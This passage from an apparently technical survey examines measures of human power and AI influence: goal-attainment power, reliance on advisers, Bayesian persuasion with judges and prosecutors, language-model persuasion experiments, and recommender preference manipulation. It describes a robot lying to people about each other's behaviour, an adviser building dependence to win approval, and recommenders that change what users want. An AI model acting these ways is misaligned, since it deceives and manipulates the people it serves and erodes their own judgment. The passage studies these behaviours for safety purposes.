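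It also accounts for confusion among options. Suppose a person is seven times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With ζ at 2, Heitzig and Potham find that such a person has the most power with about six options. Their measure falls from 1.0 bits with six options to 0.5 with 20, while empowerment would rise from 2.6 bits to 4.3.

#### Other people's goals and expectations

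When Heitzig and Potham calculate one person's capability, they average other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. Suppose the traveller needs a lift to the station from a neighbour, who has two possible goals, to help and to hinder. The average chance of a lift is 1/2, so each of the four capabilities is 1/2 and the traveller has 0 bits. If the agent makes a helpful neighbour hostile, the score stays the same, as long as the model's states do not record the neighbour's attitude. POWER would fall if it were calculated using the neighbour's actual behaviour. A measure that ignores people's actual goals can therefore miss a change in someone else's goals, even when that change removes all of the traveller's options.

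Unlike changing people's goals, changing what they expect of one another can raise the score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour if the truth would leave them able to attain less. Suppose two neighbours could repair a bridge together, but each expects the other to stay at home. If a robot told each of them that the other had already agreed to help, both would come, as each had been led to expect, and they would repair the bridge. In a social dilemma, where each would do better by leaving the work to the other, the robot might have to keep lying.

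Heitzig and Potham present this as a hypothesis without a formal analysis, and they are unsure whether it would be a fault, since it happens only when it increases people's total power. As a possible remedy, they suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. The penalty would discourage this kind of lie but not a change in goals.

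#### Bringing actual goals back

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise between their approach and systems that try to learn what a person wants. The robot would start out not knowing the person's goals, update its beliefs about them as it observes the person, and weight each goal by its probability instead of counting all goals equally.

The old incentive then returns. In the version with the unreliable seaside train, suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.7 to the goal the traveller seems to have and 0.1 to each of the others. Before the persuasion, the weighted sum is 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.475. Afterwards, the lake has the 0.7 weight, and the sum is 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.925. The robot gains almost a full bit by getting the traveller to want what is easy. It would gain nothing if it had to keep its weights from before the persuasion.

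### Fixing the goal in advance

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make an assumption of this kind in their work on goal revelation, or how much events show about a person's goal. They divide time into windows. The person's goal is fixed before each window begins, and so are the probabilities that the observer assigns to the possible goals. Neither depends on what the robot does. They then prove that

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

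where the directed information is what the person's actual behaviour transmits to the outcome, and B is a number that rises with goal-attainment power. For N equally likely goals that no outcome satisfies two of at once,

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I / N

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e. B counts as 0 once e exceeds (N − 1)/N.

The proof has one step for each inequality. An observer can guess that the person wanted whatever they ended up with, and this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Success therefore guarantees some revelation, and e is the highest error rate consistent with the person's power. A goal can affect the outcome only through the person's actions, so revelation cannot exceed what those actions transmit. Empowerment is a maximum over all possible behaviour, including the person's actual behaviour,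 so it is at least as large as what their actions transmit.

When all four trains run, every quantity in the chain is 2 bits. When the seaside train is unreliable, B falls to 1.0 bits. The others stay at 2 bits because a traveller still at the station must have wanted the seaside.

The traveller's change of mind affects the results of these formulas if "goal" means the goal they arrived with. Suppose the agent persuades every traveller to go to the lake. Their behaviour no longer depends on their initial goal, so goal revelation is 0. Only travellers who already wanted the lake attain their initial goal, so the four capabilities are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and goal-attainment power falls from 2 bits to log₂ 1, or 0. Empowerment is still 2 bits. If the agent instead replaced each initial goal with a different one, and never replaced two initial goals with the same one, revelation would stay at 2 bits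 but no traveller would attain their initial goal.

So the same formula gives 2 bits or 0 bits after the persuasion, depending on when the modeller reads the goal. The Hoede-Bakker voting index has the same problem with voters' inclinations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let the person have a new goal in each window, so an agent could change the traveller's mind overnight and the next day's score would show no loss.

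They also propose a check that a company could run on its records. It needs two figures: P, the share of windows in which people attain the goal they were pursuing, and K, the average number of the N goals that an outcome satisfies, intended or not. If the goals are equally common, goal revelation is at least

P · log₂(P / q) + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P) / (1 − q)), with q = K / N

where q is the success rate to expect by chance. In the train example, K is 1 and q is 1/4. Travellers who all get where they want have a P of 1, and the formula gives 2 bits. If the agent sends everyone to the lake and the records contain initial goals, P falls to 1/4 and the formula gives 0. But if staff ask travellers where they want to go just before boarding, P is still 1. The only sign of influence would be that everyone gives the same answer, which breaks the assumption that goals are equally common. Ruiz-Serra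 and colleagues intend the check for monitoring only, since rewarding a system for a good result would corrupt the records.

### What a person can guarantee

The initial-goal score measures what the traveller will do. If power is an ability, as Morriss argued, a traveller who has come to prefer the lake may have lost none, because the seaside train is still there and nobody would stop them from boarding it. Oberman measures ability by the person's own standard, and his measure separates these two ideas. For a person who has utility u and relies on an adviser, the *guaranteed value* is

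W(s, ε) = max over the person's policies of [ min over the adviser's messages of V ]

where V is the value by the standard of u. As before, ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows advice. The person chooses the best plan for the rest of their behaviour, and the formula assumes that the adviser then sends the messages that do the most harm.

With all trains running, a traveller who follows advice half the time can guarantee only a 1/2 chance of reaching the seaside, and the same is true of the lake and the other two places. Oberman proves that greater reliance never raises the guaranteed value for any utility, as long as the adviser can recommend whatever the person would have done anyway. He also shows that if each step is worth between 0 and 1, reliance of ε lowers the guaranteed value by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ at 0.9, reliance of 5 per cent could lower it by up to 5 out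 of a possible 10, because one bad step can make later steps worse.

Reliance is part of the state, and the adviser's messages change it:

next ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

Here η is how much a message builds dependence and δ is how fast dependence fades. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can't find the way alone. The driver wants to reach the same places throughout.

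An adviser rewarded for users' approval may have a reason to build dependence, because users who defer to it second-guess it less and rate it higher. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds dependence lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round and closes 1 per cent of the gap between current and full reliance. Each unit of reliance adds 1 to approval in every later round. If reliance never fades, sending some of these messages increases the adviser's total discounted approval when its discount factor exceeds about 0.91. At 0.95, if users start with no reliance, the best policy is to send 64 of them, which raises reliance to about 47 per cent, and then give only helpful answers.

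Oberman measures loss by comparing what the initial person could have attained alone, judged by their initial utility, with what they can attain now given the adviser's actual messages. A good adviser reduces the loss and may make it negative.

This model does not cover changes in what a person wants, which Oberman leaves for later work. If persuasion has changed only what the traveller wants and ε is still 0, the guaranteed value for the seaside is still 1. The loss is 0 because the formula assumes that the person keeps making the best choices for their initial utility. If a modeller replaced that assumption with what the traveller now does, the loss would be 1. The traveller can still reach the seaside but is no longer disposed to go, and whether that is a loss of power depends on whether someone still has an ability that they no longer have any reason to exercise.

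### Winning over the guard

Oberman considers the worst message the adviser could send, even if the adviser is kind, and connects this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as *non-domination*. In Pettit's view, people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does.

IEET's *Freedom* sets out the two steps by which Pettit reaches this view. Following Berlin, he first rejects the idea that freedom is getting what you want, using the example of a prisoner who adapts to the warden's preferences. He then uses a similar argument, about ingratiation, against Berlin's own view that freedom is the absence of interference. If prisoners can't free themselves by learning to like their cells, it would be odd if they could do so by charming the warden into leaving the door open.

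Suppose a guard at the station has locked the gate to the seaside platform. The traveller, who wants the seaside, could respond in several ways:

| Response | Chance of attaining current goal | Trains the traveller can take now | Trains the traveller can take whatever the guard decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Learn to want the lake | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Charm the guard into opening the gate | 1 | 4 | 3 |
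| Get a key | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Learning to want the lake improves only the chance of attaining the current goal. Charming the guard makes one more train available, but the guard can lock the gate again tomorrow. Of the three changes, only getting a key raises all three numbers.

The last column also has a drawback. A patient who follows an excellent doctor's advice has a low guaranteed value because the doctor could give terrible advice, yet most people would rather have the doctor than not. Oberman's allowance for good advisers deals with this when he measures loss, but it does not raise the guaranteed value.

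Pettit's idea suggests extending the guarantee to goals by taking the worst case over everything the agent might persuade the person to want, and judging the resulting behaviour by the person's initial goal. An agent that could convert the traveller would then reduce the traveller's guarantee to 0 even before trying to. This would register both the unused ability that POWER misses in the spectator's case and the influence over desires that Lukes described. But it would also give low scores to anyone who can change their mind, and the highest scores to people who can't be persuaded of anything.

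### People who cannot be influenced

A person who cannot be influenced also cannot learn. Suppose two train lines lead to the seaside, only one is open each day, and a posted notice identifies the open line. A traveller who ignores the notice and picks a line at random gets there half the time. One who follows the notice gets there every time if it is true and never if an agent has reversed it. The traveller's guaranteed chance of arriving is therefore 1/2, which ignoring the notice secures and using it cannot improve. A worst-case measure thus assigns no value to information that might be false, however reliable it has been.

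Oberman's definition excludes this kind of learning in any case. The part of the person's behaviour that doesn't follow advice cannot respond to it, so a driver who is told to turn cannot infer that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. He shows that allowing the person to use advice in this way can never lower the guaranteed value, because the person could still ignore it. This result covers changes to beliefs and plans but not to goals, because a person who acquires a new goal stops choosing plans to serve the old one.

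Abel and colleagues describe the trade-off in general terms. Their measure of plasticity, or openness to influence, applies to people as well as machines. They suggest that a system whose inputs cannot affect its outputs probably isn't an agent, and they speculate that something is an agent exactly when both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. By this standard, a traveller who can neither learn nor be persuaded gains safety but is no longer an agent.

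They also prove that the two capacities can compete. Over any stretch of interaction that starts at the beginning,

shared information = influence of actions on observations + influence of observations on actions

where the shared information is what the whole sequence of actions and the whole sequence of observations reveal about each other. Suppose a person and their surroundings exchange ten signals each way, and every signal is a yes or a no. The shared information is at most 10 bits. If 7 of them come from the surroundings' influence on the person, then at most 3 can come from the person's influence on the surroundings.

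One could reply that people need plastic beliefs but not plastic goals. A traveller with a fixed desire for the seaside could read every notice and still never be persuaded to want a different destination. Abel and colleagues' measure cannot express this distinction, because it counts the effect of observations on actions whether that effect comes through beliefs or through goals. Fixed goals would also rule out much of what people value about growing up. Someone who visits the lake for the first time may like it better than the seaside and go there every summer afterwards. Their initial-goal score falls from 1 to 0, just as it does for a traveller whom an agent has worn down with propaganda.

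Plasticity after the change could distinguish some of these cases. The summer visitor might return to the seaside if the lake became crowded, whereas a convert who no longer responds to anything has a plasticity of 0. Heroin addicts would be harder to classify, since they may respond to a lot of information as long as it concerns heroin.

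## Bayesian persuasion as a measure of power over beliefs

People who learn from others give those others some power over what they do. Economists have a model of this power for a learner who reasons perfectly and knows what the other side wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set it out as a game between a sender and a receiver:

1. Both start with the same *prior*, a probability for each possible truth about the matter in question.
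2. The sender publicly commits to a *signal*, a rule that gives the probability of each message for each possible truth.
3. The rule produces a message, which the sender can't hide or alter.
4. The receiver updates the prior by Bayes' rule to get a *posterior*, then takes the action that is best for her own goal.

The sender can't pay or threaten the receiver, or otherwise change what she gets from each action.

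### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge believes a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. She wants only to give the right verdict, and the prosecutor wants only a conviction. He must report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides how to investigate, for instance which tests to order and what to ask an expert witness.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best test points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees this result thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. She is therefore indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that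 only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

To see why he can't do better, write μ₀(ω) for the prior probability of a truth ω, π(s | ω) for the probability of message s given that truth, and P(s) for the overall probability of s. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

μₛ(ω) = π(s | ω) · μ₀(ω) / P(s)

Multiplying by P(s) and adding up over all messages gives

Σ P(s) · μₛ(ω) = μ₀(ω) · Σ π(s | ω) = μ₀(ω)

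because the probabilities of the messages add up to 1. The posteriors therefore average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction on a sender. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it. The judge convicts only if her posterior for guilt is at least 0.5, so if she convicts with probability c, the average posterior is at least 0.5c. That average has to be 0.3, so c is at most 0.6.

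The general solution uses the graph of v(μ), the sender's expected payoff when the receiver's belief is μ. The *concave closure* V is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below v, and the sender's highest achievable expected payoff is V(μ₀). For the prosecutor, v is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Its concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, so V(0.3) is 0.6. The best test produces the beliefs at the two ends of that line, μ = 0 (certain innocence) 40 per cent of the time and μ = 0.5 (an even chance of guilt) 60 per cent of the time.

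If v is already concave, the sender gains nothing from any signal. If v is convex, the sender does best by revealing everything.

### A score comparable with POWER

Kamenica and Gentzkow give the sender one known goal, whereas POWER averages over many, and the scores below come from combining their model with POWER by hand. Suppose the agent is the prosecutor, and its rewards for conviction and acquittal are drawn from the same uniform distribution as those for X and Y in the running example. An agent that prefers acquittal orders no investigation, and one that prefers conviction makes conviction as likely as possible. If c is the highest chance of conviction the agent can arrange, its POWER is 1/2 + c/6.

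| What the agent can do | Highest chance of conviction | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Order a perfect investigation or none | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Design any investigation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Command the judge | 1 | 0.67 |

Controlling what the judge learns therefore adds 60 per cent as much POWER as commanding her would. The share depends on p, her prior probability of guilt. If p is below 1/2, POWER is 1/2 + p/3. If p is above 1/2, she convicts by default, so the agents that want an acquittal are the ones that need to persuade her, and POWER is 1/2 + (1 − p)/3. The agent has no power over a judge who is certain either way, but if p is exactly 1/2, it has as much power as if it commanded her.

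As with desires, changing the beliefs of a mere spectator would leave this score at 0.5. Counting the bits of information that the listener receives would include the spectator, but it would not track how often the prosecutor wins a conviction. A perfect investigation gives the judge 0.88 bits about guilt, while the prosecutor's preferred test gives her only 0.28 bits but produces twice as many convictions.

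### What the judge loses

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. With the prosecutor's best test, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the 70 innocent ones, which is again 70 per cent.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, explain this by giving each verdict one point if it is correct and one point if it is a conviction. An innocent defendant always yields one point, since the judge either acquits correctly or convicts wrongly. A guilty defendant yields at most two. The average is therefore at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 points. If convictions contribute 0.6 points, correct verdicts can contribute at most 0.7, so the judge is right at most 70% of the time.

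Yachbes and Tardos apply the count to an AI system that sees a string of ones and zeros and wants a human to guess "one" as often as possible, while the human wants to guess correctly. If the digits are independent, the human guesses no better with the system's best signal than with the prior alone. If they are correlated, the human may gain, because evidence about one digit can be evidence about another. The human's score never rises by more than half, and in one six-digit example it rises by 26 per cent.

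So the receiver may gain nothing from a signal, but she can't expect to do worse with it. This follows from a theorem David Blackwell published in 1953. One signal is at least as informative as another if adding noise to the first could reproduce the second. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their goal, can expect to do at least as well with the first signal as with the second. (Oberman's order on sets of futures has the same form.) A signal that reveals nothing is a noisy version of any other, so the receiver can expect to do at least as well with any signal as with none. She can always ignore the message and act as she would have without it. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) uses the same theorem to work out which average beliefs a sender's signal can produce.

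Some goals benefit even from the prosecutor's test. Suppose a judge values convicting a guilty defendant three times as much as acquitting an innocent one. Without evidence she convicts everyone and scores 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average. With the test she convicts when it points to guilt, acquits otherwise, and scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The judge's own POWER therefore rises. If each combination of verdict and truth gets an independent uniform reward, a calculation by hand gives:

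| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts | The judge's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0.626 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% | 0.637 |
| Perfect | 30% | 100% | 0.667 |

An option-based measure thus never records a persuaded party of this kind as losing power, and here it records a small gain while the prosecutor gets his way. The people who lose are the innocent defendants. All of them would have gone free without the test, and three in seven are now convicted. (Whether the prosecutor has manipulated the judge is a separate question.)

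### When the sender cannot commit

The prosecutor's success depends on the judge knowing the rule behind the message. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with cases in which something enforces the rule. The United States Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, schools publish their grading policies, and major journals consider a medical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

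Suppose instead that the prosecutor learns the truth and can then say whatever he likes. If some message led the judge to convict, he would send it every time, so she would learn nothing from it and would acquit. His chance of a conviction falls from 0.6 to 0, and the agent's POWER falls to 0.5. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they can't be verified and sending them doesn't itself change anyone's payoff. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. When the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the truth, the difference between commitment and cheap talk can be shown geometrically, as *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) illustrates. Commitment gives the sender the concave closure of v. Cheap talk gives only the quasiconcave closure, which fills in dips in the curve but does not connect a low point to a high one. The prosecutor's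 v has no dips, so cheap talk does not help him.

Cheap talk works better when the two parties partly agree. In Crawford and Sobel's main example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, the receiver wants to choose that number, and the sender wants her to choose that number plus b. The sender can credibly reveal only an interval that contains the truth, and each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If b is 0.12, there are at most two intervals, 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1, and the receiver chooses their midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender who sees exactly 0.26 wants her to choose 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints, so he has no reason to misreport. If b is 0.01, there can be seven intervals, and if b is 0.25 or more, the sender can't credibly reveal anything.

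Senders have substitutes for committing to a signaling rule. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that a sender who can't make this commitment can do as well as in a comparable persuasion model by committing to payments, with terms chosen at random in private. A receiver may also learn the signaling rule from experience. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) bound how much a sender loses if the receiver has to infer the rule from repeated encounters. The bound grows with the number of possible messages and shrinks as the receiver's best actions become more distinct.

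Even without any of these, 0.6 is useful as an upper bound. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating gives the sender more, provided the receiver shares the sender's prior and updates correctly.

### Different priors and faulty updating

Someone expects an agent's posteriors to average to that agent's prior only if they share the prior. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. The bureaucrat's effort rises with the benefit the bureaucrat expects from the policy, but at a decreasing rate. If both hold the same prior, no policy experiment can raise the effort that the politician expects. If their priors differ, an experiment may raise it, because the politician may expect the results to make the bureaucrat more optimistic about the policy.

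The protection from Blackwell's theorem also depends on the accuracy of the receiver's prior. Suppose the judge believes 30 per cent of defendants are guilty but only 10 per cent are. She expects to be right at least as often by following the prosecutor's test as by acquitting everyone. In fact, the test leads her to convict all the guilty defendants and three sevenths of the innocent ones, so she is right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if she had acquitted everyone.

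She can also lose by updating badly. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, collect several rules that economists and psychologists use for people who depart from Bayes' rule. In one, the person ends up between the correct posterior and some reference belief, such as the prior:

belief = χ · prior + (1 − χ) · correct posterior

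In another, Grether's model, the person raises the prior to a power α and the likelihood of the message to a power β, then rescales:

belief in ω ∝ π(s | ω)^β · μ₀(ω)^α

A β above 1 means reading too much into evidence, and an α below 1 means neglecting the base rate. Applying these rules to the judge by hand, and letting the prosecutor design the best test for each, gives:

| The judge | Convictions | Correct verdicts | The agent's POWER |
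|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 60% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Moves half as far as she should (χ = 1/2) | 43% | 87% | 0.57 |
| Over-reads evidence (β = 2, α = 1) | 76% | 54% | 0.63 |

The judge who over-reads evidence does worse than if she had heard none, while the stubborn judge does better than the rational one because the prosecutor has to produce stronger evidence to move her. But a judge with χ above 5/7 is so stubborn that she would acquit even a defendant whose guilt was proven.

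According to Cheng and colleagues, de Clippel and Zhang proved in 2022 that, for a broad class of distortions, such errors cannot be ranked by how much they help a sender. For any two distinct updating rules in that class, which one helps the sender more depends on the persuasion problem.

### Offering an explanation instead of evidence

Persuaders often tell people how to interpret facts they already have, without adding new ones. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam study a receiver who already knows the data and hears a proposed explanation of it. The receiver adopts the explanation if it makes the data more probable than her own did, and then updates her beliefs as if it were true.

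Suppose the judge knows the defendant left town after the crime. She thinks guilty and innocent defendants each have a 20 per cent chance of leaving, so this fact doesn't change her belief about the defendant's guilt. The prosecutor proposes that the guilty always leave and the innocent never do. His account gives a 30 per cent chance that a defendant leaves, compared with 20 per cent on hers, so she adopts it and becomes certain that the defendant is guilty.

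If the defendant had stayed and hired a lawyer, the prosecutor could have said the same about hiring a lawyer. Suppose a defendant might do any of five things, and the judge thinks each is equally likely for the guilty and the innocent. The prosecutor can then get a conviction whatever the defendant does. The judge's posterior is 1 every time, so it no longer averages to her prior of 0.3. She convicts everyone and is right 30 per cent of the time, while the agent's POWER reaches 0.67, the same as if it commanded her.

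A good explanation of her own would protect the judge from being persuaded to convict. Her prior probability of guilt is 0.3, so any account that leaves her at least half sure of guilt gives the known fact a probability of at most 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If her own account gives the fact a higher probability than that, she will not switch to one that leads her to convict.

### Language models as senders

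Since 2025, researchers have had language models play these games. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models in settings for which economists had published solutions. Only two, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the solutions closely enough for use in the main experiment.

To see how far models can shift opinions, Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had them argue for contested claims to another language model, which rated its support from 1 to 7. With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, the average shifts were:

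| Sender | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Reinforcement learning raised the shift that a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, produced over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38. In the one-round game, the choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. DeepSeek-R1 moved a Mistral-7B receiver by 1.48 points, and even the untrained Llama-3.2-3B moved it by 1.21. The shift therefore reflects the listener as much as the persuader's power. The senders also didn't commit to a rule, so the shifts don't test the theory's upper limit on persuasion.

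*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the persuader's commitment to a rule for choosing messages with a declaration of that rule. A model selling a car might tell the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, there is an 80 per cent chance that the seller is lying. The buyer can then apply Bayes' rule to the seller's claims about the car. With GPT-5 as the persuader and other language models as the audience, messages that spelled out the calculation succeeded 98 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for a simple appeal. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 51 to 95 per cent. But nothing held the persuader to the declared rate of lying, and a rational buyer would doubt the declaration as well as the sales talk. The results therefore measure how readily the audience accepted a claim about the persuader's rule, whereas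 Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver knows the rule for certain.

Strategic advisers that can't commit to a reporting rule should be vague. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Crawford and Sobel's game, using 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. They typically reported the true number plus their bias. A receiver who notices this can subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Telling them to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

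The reasoning models could name a correct interval when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals to use. They did so in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model, while the other models almost never did. The team's original software misread intervals as single numbers, which made these strategic messages look nearly meaningless until the team found and corrected the error. However, the models got their payoffs from a prompt, and a model trained on such a payoff might behave differently.

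The experiment closest to the example of the judge is by Cheng and colleagues, who turned trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into games in which a language model plays the court and receives the evidence in three rounds. After the first round, GPT-5, instructed to follow Bayes' rule, convicted 87.0 per cent of defendants if the most damaging evidence came first and 21.9 per cent if it came last. The court had seen different evidence in the two cases, so this gap alone does not show an error. But the order of evidence should not matter to a Bayesian who has seen all of it, and Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested departed from this rule to some extent. They also trained small models as prosecutors. Those trained against courts with various biases moved beliefs 2.5 to 12 per cent further than those trained only against Bayesian courts.

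### What the judge wants

Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence what people do: change their incentives, make an outcome easier for them to achieve, or give them information. Bayesian persuasion is the third. A bribe or a threat changes which verdict is best for the judge, but none of the three methods changes what the judge ultimately cares about.

Suppose the agent could change the judge's goal so that she values convicting a guilty defendant three times as much as acquitting an innocent one. She then convicts everyone without investigation, as in the earlier example. Her belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, so a measure of power over beliefs does not detect this influence, while the agent that can do this has a POWER of 0.67. By her old standard, she is now right 30 per cent of the time instead of 70. By her new one, she scores 0.9, compared with 0.7 if she had acquitted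 everyone. Blackwell's theorem cannot be used to determine whether she is worse off, because it compares signals for someone whose goal stays the same.

Her verdicts also match those of the judge who accepted the prosecutor's explanations, so one could not tell from a court's records whether the prosecutor had changed her beliefs or her values. Cheng and You's scale doesn't distinguish the two either. A model that moves from opposing a policy to supporting it may have learned something about the policy's effects or come to weigh them differently, and the rating is the same in both cases.

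## Measuring the influence of learning systems on preferences

Recommender systems choose posts, videos and articles for people and learn from their clicks. Researchers who worry about such systems have tried to measure changes in users directly, instead of scoring the outcomes a system can reach. Their measures concern three properties. A system has the *capacity* to influence someone if it could change what they want. It has an *incentive* to do so if the change would raise its own score. It has *exercised* influence if the person now wants something they would not otherwise have wanted. A system can have the capacity without the incentive, and it can change people by accident.

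To measure how much a learning system has influenced a user's preferences, we need to know what the user would have wanted without it. Dahl needed a similar comparison to measure power, but his was with what a respondent would otherwise have done.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean any change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender may change its mix of users, for instance if inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, or it may change what its existing users are interested in. The shift can also be desirable, as when a collision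 alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

Krueger and colleagues study when a learning algorithm will discover that causing a shift improves its performance. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. A common way to hide an incentive is to make the learner *myopic*, so that it optimizes only for the current step. A myopic recommender should have no reason to choose today's recommendation to make a user more predictable tomorrow.

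To check whether this works, they built what programmers call a unit test, a very small problem with a known right answer. The learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, and its reward depends on its previous action and its current one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 1/2 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time, even though always defecting earns −1/2 per step and always cooperating earns 0. A learner that cooperates fails this test, because it gives up reward now to create a better situation later, as a manipulative recommender would.

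Simple myopic learners almost always defected, as they should. Krueger and colleagues then added *meta-learning*, in which an outer algorithm adjusts the learners. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The reward table stayed the same and each learner remained myopic, but with large populations and short intervals the learners often cooperated.

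One reason is that the outer algorithm compares learners after several steps, when earlier cooperation has already increased their rewards. But learners also failed when the outer algorithm compared them after every step. An example with five learners shows how this can happen. If all of them cooperate, each earns 0. A learner that switches to defecting earns 1/2, and the outer algorithm replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original earns −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. The outer algorithm then replaces the original defector instead of another cooperator. So cooperation can persist even though the outer algorithm uses only the latest step's rewards.

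The proposed remedy is *context swapping*. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without meta-learning. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

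Failures also occurred without meta-learning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the experimenters gave it one artificial memory of defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without that start it always learned to defect, and with context swapping it passed every time.

The unit test involves no people, so it needs no assumption about what an undisturbed person would want. It uses a learner's actions to measure whether a training method leads the learner to act on an incentive. Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which they could measure how far users' interests shifted from their starting point. Users became more interested in whatever the system put at the top, and more loyal to the service if the top article interested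 them.

Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the user base usually collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only above 60 per cent accuracy, and less below that. Context swapping didn't help, and Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable once the copies of the environment have drifted apart, because the best recommendations may then differ between them.

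Krueger and colleagues designed this simulation so that any recommender changes its users. The informative result comes from comparing the two ways of training, which shows that a developer can increase a system's influence on people without changing the goal the system is given.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines recommenders designed to plan ahead, which try to maximise total clicks over a series of recommendations. *User tampering* means raising that total by changing what the user wants.

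They call tampering *learnable* if the system has both the capacity and the incentive for it, meaning that it can affect the user's preferences and some such effect would increase its expected reward. This adds a requirement of actual gain to the control incentives that Everitt and colleagues identify from causal diagrams. A system *exploits* tampering if it has learned to make recommendations that differ, in at least one situation, from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

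Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that tampering with a user differs from tampering with a reward function. When a recommender changes a user's preferences, the rule "one point per click" stays as the designers wrote it. The preferences affect which clicks follow which recommendations, so they are part of the transitions, as other people are in every model in the style of Sutton and Barto. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering don't carry over to user tampering. They require that the hidden quantity the agent might tamper with has no effect on the next state, whereas a recommender's state is useful only because it records how users with hidden preferences responded.

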